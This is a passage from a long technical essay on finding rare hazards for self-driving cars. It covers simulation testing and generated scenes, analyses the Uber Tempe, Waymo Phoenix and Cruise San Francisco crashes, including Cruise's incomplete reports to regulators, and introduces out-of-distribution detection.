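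Sixteen experts identified 122 difficult conditions in four workshops. Zhu acknowledges that nobody can prove such a list complete in an open world, and that its contents depend on what the experts happen to know.

### Searching in a simulator

Simulation search can test far more combinations of conditions than a workshop can. Engineers choose what may vary, such as the speed and position of another car. A program runs the driving software in many scenarios that differ in these ways and scores how close each one comes to an accident. It then slightly alters the most dangerous scenarios and runs them again.

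*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) searched for faults in the planning software of Apollo, an open-source level 4 system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo assigns each moment of driving to one of 14 situations, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. The researchers found 80 possible transitions between situations in the code and selected 30 that they could test in their simulator. They combined these with 32 ways one other car travelling in the same direction might behave. This gave 712 starting scenarios, which the search expanded into 20,635 test cases.

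The tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues grouped into 156 distinct cases and traced to 15 faults. At most 113 of the 520 were collisions. In the others, the car got stuck, failed to reach its destination or did not carry out an emergency stop or pull-over correctly. The researchers patched four of the faults, and those problems disappeared.

One fault occurred at an ordinary stop sign. Apollo stops at a sign by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and it removes the wall only while it classifies the situation as a stop sign. In the test, the car tried to change lanes before turning right at the junction. The lane change failed, so Apollo planned a new route and classified the situation again. By then the front of the car had crossed the stop line, and the new classification was ordinary lane following. Apollo therefore never removed the wall, and the car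 did not move again.

The tests exercised 84 per cent of the planner's functions and 63 per cent of the outcomes of its decisions. These figures measure coverage of existing code only, so they don't show whether the planner lacks a rule that nobody thought to write.

The search also depends on what its designers allow to vary. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that users generally choose the parameters themselves, without drawing on crash records. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator intended to find unknown events, but even there each kind of trouble has a predefined trigger, behaviour and probability. Only the reaction of the surrounding traffic can be new. If the simulator closes a lane, for example, other vehicles change their routes and create congestion that nobody scripted.

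### Generating rare scenes

A learned world model removes the need to build each object and movement by hand. It is trained on recordings and generates the data a vehicle's sensors would record next, given the vehicle's movements. Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to produce matching camera and lidar data. Its engineers can request scenes in words, such as a tornado, an elephant or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo says its model can show situations its fleet never observed because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. The announcement includes no measurements of how realistic these scenes are or whether training on them makes the cars safer.

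In *M⁴World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how generated scenes affect the detection of one rare object, a truck hauling trees. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0 per cent of these trucks. After the researchers added 500 generated clips to the training data, it found 69.7 per cent, and its performance on ordinary scenes hardly changed. But the world model that generated the clips first needed a few real clips of tree-hauling trucks. The method therefore works well once somebody has identified a rare object and found some footage of it.

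Results for whole driving systems are less consistent. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that after training with generated dangerous scenes, one system's collision rate in simulated crash tests fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, but another's fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that each system improved most when trained on scenes designed to exploit its own weaknesses. A library of generated scenes that helps one company may therefore do little for another.

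Generated scenes also need checking before they count as evidence. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only cars in it, and an apparent collision may be an error in the generated world. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 360 requests to one generator and judged that 304 runs fully met the requested conditions. They propose counting only distinct, plausible failures and stopping a test campaign when new runs no longer add any. Reaching that point would show that the generator can produce few new failures for that kind of scenario, but real roads could still present others.

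### Can recombination find anything new?

One objection to all these methods is that they can only recombine what their designers or training data supplied. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) supports this objection with an experiment. Ordinary driving datasets contain almost no crashes, because the drivers who record them nearly always avoid crashing. The experiment gave world models the view from half a second before impact in 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes, along with the path the car then took. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in only 9 and 12 per cent of the scenes, respectively. In one of Vista's predictions, a van crossing the car's path disappeared.

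The researchers then trained a model on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. It predicted 86 per cent of the collisions. It also predicted a collision in 8 per cent of uneventful clips from the same collection, compared with 2 per cent for the other two models. The improvement came at least partly from training the model on thousands of crashes. The test crashes came from the same collection as the training videos, so the result does not show that the model could predict a kind of crash absent from its training videos.

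Many accidents are new combinations of familiar things. Apollo's developers knew about stop signs, failed lane changes and new routes, but had not foreseen what would happen when all three came together. Pickups and tow trucks are both common, but in Phoenix in 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle.

Czarnecki's catalogue includes a crash on a motorway in Burlington, Ontario, in May 2020. A truck's tyre burst, and the truck lost control, hit a fixed object and crossed the median into oncoming traffic. The annotation lists 11 hazardous conditions that arose in less than four seconds, including a dust cloud and flying vehicle parts. Some overlap, such as "vehicle losing control" and "uncontrolled moving vehicle", but no single condition describes the danger to an oncoming car, whose software would have to deal with the truck, the debris and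 the poor visibility at once.

These examples show that recombination can uncover real hazards, but they do not show what share of accidents it could have predicted. Recombination also creates far more cases than anyone can examine. The 347 conditions in the catalogue give about 60,000 pairs and 6.9 million sets of three. Many would be impossible or harmless, but each of the rest could occur at different speeds, distances and road layouts. A search therefore needs a score to guide it, and may miss dangers the score does not reflect. One remedy is to guide the search with accident records. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses known types of pre-crash situation to choose which car should cause trouble and how. This makes the tests more realistic but keeps them close to accidents that have already happened.

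Catalogues and automated search do not reliably find hazards involving something that is missing from the ontology and the simulator and resembles nothing in the training data.

Both also depend on people to say what counts as a failure. SafePlanner's checks cover collisions, getting stuck and failing to complete the trip or an emergency manoeuvre. They would miss a car illegally passing a stopped school bus, as would a count of crashes.

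A list of hazards does not show how much risk remains. A company could handle every hazard on the list and still not know how often its vehicles would meet one that is missing from it. Czarnecki also notes that many rare conditions have no frequency statistics, so developers may have to rely on experts to sort them into broad classes of likelihood.

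## Tempe 2018 and Phoenix 2023: two hazards the software did not model

Developers can know about a hazard and still leave it out of their software. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. No part of the vehicle had failed. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the collision.

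The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an ADS still in development. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

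| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
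| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Safety driver turns the steering wheel |

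The Volvo hit her at 39 mph. It had begun to slow shortly before, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### How each new classification erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on how the software classified the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane, while an unknown object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. The tracking history was the list of places where the software had already detected the object, which showed its speed and direction.

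Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's position history. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it reclassified Herzberg as a bicycle and, with no earlier positions to use, predicted that the bicycle would stay where it was. A tenth of a second later, it had a little history and a goal for the bicycle, and predicted that it would travel along the left lane, parallel to the Volvo. Herzberg was walking across that lane towards the Volvo's. Both predictions placed her outside the Volvo's path, so neither gave the software a reason to brake.

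Classifying Herzberg correctly would have solved only part of the problem. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software gave no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, based on their measured speed and direction, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian. Because its classification of Herzberg kept changing, it could not correctly predict her path this way either.

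The final report attributes the wrong classification to the missing crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says the system could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking. The missing crosswalk therefore better explains why the software assigned no goal to the woman with a bicycle than why it classified her as a vehicle.

### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass Herzberg on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

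Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70 per cent of gravitational acceleration, or for deceleration that changed faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently.

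If the situation was still dangerous after the delay, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Herzberg's case, the software determined that it could not prevent the collision, and it sounded the alert a fifth of a second before impact.

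A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone, so that braking began 1.2 seconds before impact and stayed within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to the low 30s. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so going from no braking to the full permitted force took 1.4 seconds. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

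### The safety driver and the company

Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip, and while the Volvo was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

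The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively, and doing too little about automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails). It listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as other contributing factors.

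In autumn 2017 Uber also removed the second person from each vehicle, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people. Uber had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, even though such recordings had already shown 18 drivers breaking the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

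Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its ADS was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensor performance, but in a British test with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

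The day after the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads at all its sites. When it resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's history when the classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second delay, and the vehicle would now brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's braking system stayed on, and each vehicle carried two people again.

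Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before that time. This is strong evidence that Uber had fixed that particular failure. There is weaker evidence that false alarms did not increase. Uber reported no increase after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the Tempe vehicles had driven at up to 45 mph.

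### Phoenix: a pickup that stayed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix came up behind a tow truck that was driving straight ahead in a centre turn lane. The truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the robotaxi's lane. The front left of the robotaxi hit the pickup. The robotaxi had no passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

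The pickup stayed at an angle to the truck towing it, whereas a trailer swings out of line on a bend and then settles back. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle is steered well to one side. On a pickup facing backwards, that is the front axle, the one connected to the steering wheel. If its wheels are turned, the pickup swings round until they roll in the direction of travel, and its body stays at an angle for as long as the truck keeps moving.

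Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the incorrect prediction of the pickup's path to this "persistent orientation mismatch" but does not specify the predicted path. Gilboy (2024) wrote in *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes* that the robotaxi misinterpreted the pair's direction of travel. It may instead have expected the pickup to swing back into line and clear the lane, as a trailer would.

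### The same error two minutes later

The tow truck drove on, and another Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Waymo's crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, put the collisions two minutes apart. *Report 30270-7013* describes a southbound robotaxi at 10:25 Pacific time, with a listed speed of 35 mph. *Report 30270-6878* describes an eastbound one at 10:27, with a listed speed of 23 mph. The direction and speed had changed, but the pickup was still at an angle and both robotaxis had the same software flaw.

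Suppose that one human driver in 100 would misjudge such a pickup. If two drivers pass it and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both misjudge it is 1 in 10,000. The mistakes of two robotaxis with identical software are not independent, because if the software misjudges the pickup once, it will probably do so again in similar conditions. Human drivers share some weaknesses too, such as poor vision in fog, but they do not all have exactly the same gap in their knowledge.

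Identical software makes collisions occur in clusters, though it does not necessarily increase their total number. Such clusters distort the Good–Turing estimate. After 10:27, this pickup no longer counted as a type seen once, although a single tow truck had caused both events.

The first collision could have served as a warning to the rest of the fleet. Waymo's accounts do not mention one, and two minutes is very little time to give it. A person or a program would have had to work out that the pickup's angle was the problem and tell other robotaxis to avoid the pickup. Marking the location on a shared map would not have been enough, because the tow truck was moving.

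Waymo began installing a permanent software fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January 2024. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA five times and then, in February, filed a safety recall, the formal US procedure for repairing a safety defect. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo reported that all of them had the defect and had received the new software before the filing.

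Identical software also made this repair so effective. A human driver who hits a badly towed pickup may be more careful next time, but other drivers learn nothing from it. Waymo could change the behaviour of its whole fleet after two minor collisions. But any flaw it has not yet found is also in every vehicle, and the fleet has grown. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the end of that year, covered 3,067.

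A larger fleet also encounters rare situations more often. Waymo called the towing arrangement exceptionally rare, and by February 2024 it had driven just over 10 million miles without a human driver. One such tow truck in that distance is too little evidence to estimate a rate confidently. But if the rate were about one per 10 million miles, a fleet driving millions of miles a week, as Waymo's does in 2026, would encounter one every few weeks.

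### Who could have foreseen the collisions

Uber foresaw that pedestrians in Tempe might cross a road away from a crosswalk, as almost anyone could have. It trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the ADS was driving. Uber's vehicles had covered the route about 50,000 times. The central reservation, where Herzberg started to cross, had decorative brickwork that looked like a path and, next to it, four signs forbidding pedestrians to cross.

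The crash was therefore not a black swan by Taleb's first criterion. Uber's engineers may have missed how their own rules would combine. One rule dropped an object's history when its classification changed, and another assigned no goal to jaywalkers. The NTSB does not report that anyone had worked out what would happen if a jaywalker's classification kept changing for several seconds. Even if nobody had, Uber has little excuse, because it knew its system was unfinished and had weakened the safeguards around it.

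The Phoenix pickup is a harder case. Tow truck drivers presumably know what happens when a vehicle is towed backwards with its steered wheels turned, but few software engineers would have listed it as a hazard. They did have one relevant warning from March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed more than eight months before the Phoenix collisions, explains that the rear section of the bus had hidden the front section. The software assumed that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the robotaxi braked too late.

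Both robotaxi companies' software misjudged how one part of a coupled vehicle would move. A developer who read Cruise's report could reasonably have decided to test other coupled vehicles, including ones on tow. The developer would have been less likely to think of a steered rear axle, because Cruise's problem involved a hidden front section and a bus that was slowing down. Pairing "towed vehicle" with a guideword such as "misaligned" looks obvious only in hindsight. The general type of hazard was foreseeable in 2023, but this form of it probably was not, except to people who had seen it happen.

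### Checking predictions against observed motion

A vehicle can detect that its predictions about an object are wrong without identifying the object. In Tempe, the software repeatedly predicted that Herzberg would stay still or travel along the left lane. Judging by the lane widths in NTSB's report, she walked about 30 feet across the road between detection and impact, at roughly 5.5 feet per second. A prediction that she was stationary would have been off by more than 5 feet after one second, far more than the usual measurement error of lidar. The vehicle had recorded her positions but stopped using them, which makes her movement an "unknown known" in Madala and Do's sense.

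To catch this kind of failure, the software could keep each object's past positions regardless of how it is classified, and compare each new position with the predicted one. Small prediction errors are normal and tend to cancel out because they point in different directions. Herzberg's movement would have produced errors that kept pointing towards the Volvo's lane. Once this pattern appeared, the software could ignore the assumed goal, predict her path from her measured movement and start to slow the car.

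The car had enough time for this to work. Even within Uber's braking limits, the Volvo needed only about 140 feet to stop, and it had that much room 2.2 seconds before impact. By then its lidar had been detecting Herzberg for three seconds. The software also kept changing its classification of her, which was a warning sign because an object does not turn from a vehicle into a bicycle, but it did not treat these changes as a reason for caution.

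Uber's repair included part of this remedy by keeping the history. That improves the prediction, but it does not by itself let the vehicle detect when a prediction keeps failing for another reason, such as a different missing goal.

In Phoenix, the pickup stayed at the same angle while the tow truck drove. If the software predicted that the pickup would swing into line, every new measurement differed from that prediction. Waymo says both collisions happened at low relative speeds, which suggests that the robotaxis had some time to detect the error. Without the predicted path, nobody outside the company can work out when a check of predictions against measurements would have detected it. Waymo may even have had such a check that was not sensitive enough. Either way, neither robotaxi detected the error in time to avoid the pickup.

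Such checks can raise false alarms, because people on the road change their minds all the time. A pedestrian stops at the kerb, or a driver brakes to look for an address, and a reasonable prediction turns out wrong. A vehicle that braked hard every time would cause the trouble that Uber's delay was meant to prevent. Slowing gently and leaving more room is a milder response, so developers can trigger it on weaker evidence.

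The check also differs from a detector of unfamiliar input, which tests whether sensor data resemble the training data. Pedestrians, bicycles and pickups are all familiar, so such a detector might not have flagged anything in either city. Comparing predicted and observed motion would not have helped the robotaxi that drove into wet concrete, because the concrete was not moving.

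## San Francisco 2023: a safety stop that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The software's most harmful error came after the collision, rather than before it as in Tempe and Phoenix.

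Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and filed with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the vehicle's data. The published version of Exponent's report has large gaps, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that the firm has a reputation for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). Exponent's findings against Cruise are therefore easier to trust than those in Cruise's favour.

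### Two impacts in three seconds

At 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi was waiting at a red light without passengers. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars started across the junction. A woman then stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived.

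The prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then made her stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her to the right. She landed about 21 feet in front of the robotaxi, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. The robotaxi sent its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

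Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked when she landed. A human driver would probably have hit her, because people need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and about another second to stop.

Exponent's summary also says that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. That is hard to reconcile with the firm's own figures. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was still more than 70 feet from where it would hit her, and at 17.6 mph it needed only about 15 feet to stop once its brakes took hold.

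An even earlier warning came almost five seconds before the robotaxi's impact, when its predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own route, but not whether they conflicted with each other. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that the woman might just as well have seen the Nissan and run back in front of the robotaxi. He also notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the robotaxi had accelerated.

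### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After a collision, the software's collision detection subsystem chose the car's next action. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, while a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

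The subsystem used the object's last tracked position to work out where the impact was. The woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors used for this could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. Judging by Exponent's account, correcting either error would have kept the car still. It set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph.

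Uber's software had failed in Tempe partly because it kept reclassifying a pedestrian. Cruise's software was less prone to that problem because it treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a possible person. This precaution made the robotaxi brake for an object it could no longer identify, but nothing compensated for the software also losing track of the woman's position.

### Signs of a person under the car

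The robotaxi recorded several further signs that something was wrong:

| Seconds after impact | Signal | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the woman and triggers the anti-lock brakes | Keeps the side-impact classification |
| 0 to 8.8 | Her lower legs are in view of the left side camera | Detects them briefly, but does not classify or track them |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back | Records a traction control event |
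| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others | Enters a degraded state and starts to stop |

The car came to rest after 8.8 seconds with its left rear wheel on her legs.

Coming just after an impact with a possible person, the combined wheel signals were strong evidence that someone was under the car, although each signal alone could have had a harmless cause, such as a kerb or a slippery patch. Nothing in the published analysis suggests that the software combined the signals in this way. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. A sensor under the car might have helped, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) argues that recognising the legs in the existing camera image would have been enough.

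The robotaxi finally stopped because its software classified the wheel slip as a fault in the car. Cruise graded faults on a five-level scale by how much driving ability remained. At level 3, the car could still pull over. At level 4, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and at level 5 it stopped quickly in its lane. The scale measured only the condition of the car, which had been fine until the wheels slipped, and not whether the car could move without hurting anyone. Without the wheel slip, the robotaxi might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

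### When a fallback makes things worse

Pulling over is sensible after most collisions. The damage is usually minor, such as a scraped door or a broken mirror, and a car stopped in a traffic lane may get hit from behind or delay an ambulance. City officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the rule to pull over, although the only reason given in the published investigation is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

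The rule is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its path. That is almost always the case after a scraped door, but here the woman was under the car, and the manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk injured her further.

A fallback protects people only if the system has correctly assessed its situation, and that assessment is most likely to be wrong in an emergency. Cruise's collision subsystem relied on the same object tracking that had lost the woman moments earlier, so an error in normal driving also affected the safety measure that should have contained it. One way to prevent this is to give the fallback a separate source of evidence. For example, a rule could prevent the car from moving if a wheel has ridden over something just after contact with a possible person. This would require the wheel and brake signals but not the person's exact position.

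The pull-over rule was questionable even if the software was right about the collision. The software had recorded a side impact with an object that it treated as a possible person, and it still allowed the car to drive on. Someone hit by the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheels.

### Would staying put be safer?

Koopman proposes that after a collision, a robotaxi should wait for its remote staff before it moves. In San Francisco, the wait would have been short, because the robotaxi requested help and Cruise's remote staff in Arizona had video and sound from it within five seconds of the impact. By then, however, the car was already pulling over.

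Whether to wait depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under the car or touching it, *D* the harm that moving would then do, and *W* the expected harm from standing still until a person has checked. Moving at once is better only if

*p* × *D* < *W*

On a city street with a 25 mph limit, *W* is small for a wait of a few seconds, while *D* may be a death, so even a small *p* justifies waiting.

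On a freeway, *W* is much larger, because approaching drivers may not expect a stationary car and may be unable to stop in time. A railway crossing is the extreme case, because a train cannot steer round a car and often cannot stop for it. If a train is approaching, staying put could kill the car's passengers as well as anyone trapped under it. The best protection is to enter the crossing only when there is room on the far side, but that doesn't help if a collision happens on the crossing itself.

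"Stop and stay put" therefore looks like the better default after possible contact with a person, with exceptions for the few places, such as railway crossings, where standing still is likely to be deadly. It is a worse default for an ordinary sensor fault, when nobody is likely to be under the car and pulling over clears the road. The exceptions also require reliable information about where the car is. In San Francisco the map was wrong about the edge of a lane, though railway crossings are presumably easier to map correctly.

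Waiting also works only if remote staff can see enough and answer quickly. The first clip that reached staff in Arizona lasted three seconds and showed only the impact. A crash may damage the cameras, and staff may not keep up if many vehicles call at once, as they did during a 2025 power cut in San Francisco. Robotaxis waiting for an answer then block more lanes, which the pull-over rule was meant to prevent.

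### What the recall repaired

Cruise recalled all 950 units of its driverless software in November 2023. It had changed the collision detection subsystem so that the car would have stayed stopped after the collision on 2 October. In the recall filing, Cruise listed no change to how the software predicted collisions between other road users or tracked a person after one. The repair therefore addressed the dragging, but not necessarily the car's failure to slow down beforehand.

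After searching its driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that the flaw could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, and a hazard that rare has only a 5 to 39 per cent chance of appearing over that distance. A clean record up to that evening would therefore have been weak evidence that no such flaw existed. The rate is still high for a single software flaw, at roughly one to nine times the overall death rate on US roads, although a risk of serious injury is less grave than a death.

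The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether the fleet should stop driving until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The driverless fleet kept running with the flaw until Cruise paused it on 26 October, two days after California suspended the company's permits.

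Cruise employees described the sequence of events as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman objects that such judgements should not replace methodical safety engineering, and in his *Lessons* paper he calls it quite foreseeable that a car will throw a pedestrian into another lane. The recall filing also supports him, because it says the flaw could appear after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the robotaxi's path. Someone who had tripped or collapsed in the road would meet that description without being hit by another car first.

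### What Cruise left out

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned that the robotaxi had dragged the woman. That day, the company briefed NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel found that employees probably played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole crash in both meetings, but a poor internet connection interrupted it. Cruise had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions, and nobody mentioned the dragging.

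Several participants in the NHTSA meeting recalled someone saying that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Nobody from Cruise responded that the car had done this. City officials later watched the same video without interruptions, noticed the second movement and asked about it.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. But its written reports, due one day and ten days after the crash, left out the dragging, even though NHTSA requires a description of what happened after the impact. The press office also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after senior members of the team knew it had not.

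The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

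Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000 and accept three years of conditions in return for deferred prosecution, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. A company may admit a charge partly to avoid a trial, but Quinn Emanuel's finding is also limited, because the firm worked for Cruise and did not interview the regulators.

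The omission mattered for safety as well as for the law. An engineer at another company who read Cruise's first two reports would have learned that a passing car can throw a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, but not that the robotaxi might then drive off with the pedestrian underneath. The engineer would therefore have had no reason to check their own company's pull-over rule. Cruise's earlier recall over the articulated bus had given competitors that kind of warning, but its written reports on this crash left it out for more than three weeks.

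Information also moved slowly within Cruise. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood two to three car lengths long, and remote staff had seen the car pulling over after the impact. But Cruise first rated the crash as minor, and its managers learned of the dragging only when an engineer worked it out from the vehicle's data at 3:45 the next morning. Cruise did not interview the remote staff until a week later.

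The company that discovers a new hazard often has the most to lose by describing it. Cruise's managers worried that mentioning the dragging would bring more bad press. Koopman argues that their silence about the dragging, more than the crash, eventually shut down the company's operations.

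## Experiments on recognising unfamiliar objects and scenes

A driverless vehicle can treat a strange object with extra caution only if its software detects that the object is strange. Out-of-distribution detection, or anomaly detection, is the task of finding inputs unlike a model's training data. The best detectors of 2026 find nearly all the odd objects in the standard test images but do much worse on a newer test. Even a very low error rate per image can give a moving car more false alarms than correct ones.

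### Why a model can be sure that a tiger is a person

Cityscapes is a collection of street photographs from European cities, labelled pixel by pixel with 19 classes such as road, car and person. Segmentation models trained on it assign one of these classes to every pixel of a new image. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) gave one of these models a street scene containing a tiger, and the model labelled the tiger as a person with high confidence.

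"Confidence" here is just a number that the model computes. For each pixel, it gives every class *k* a score *z*ₖ, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no class for "none of these". The probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores. In the invented example below, the unfamiliar object scores 8 points lower than the pedestrian in every class, yet the model's confidence is the same for both.

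| | Person | Car | Road | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 9 | 3 | 2 | 99.7% | −9.0 |
| Unfamiliar object | 1 | −5 | −6 | 99.7% | −1.0 |

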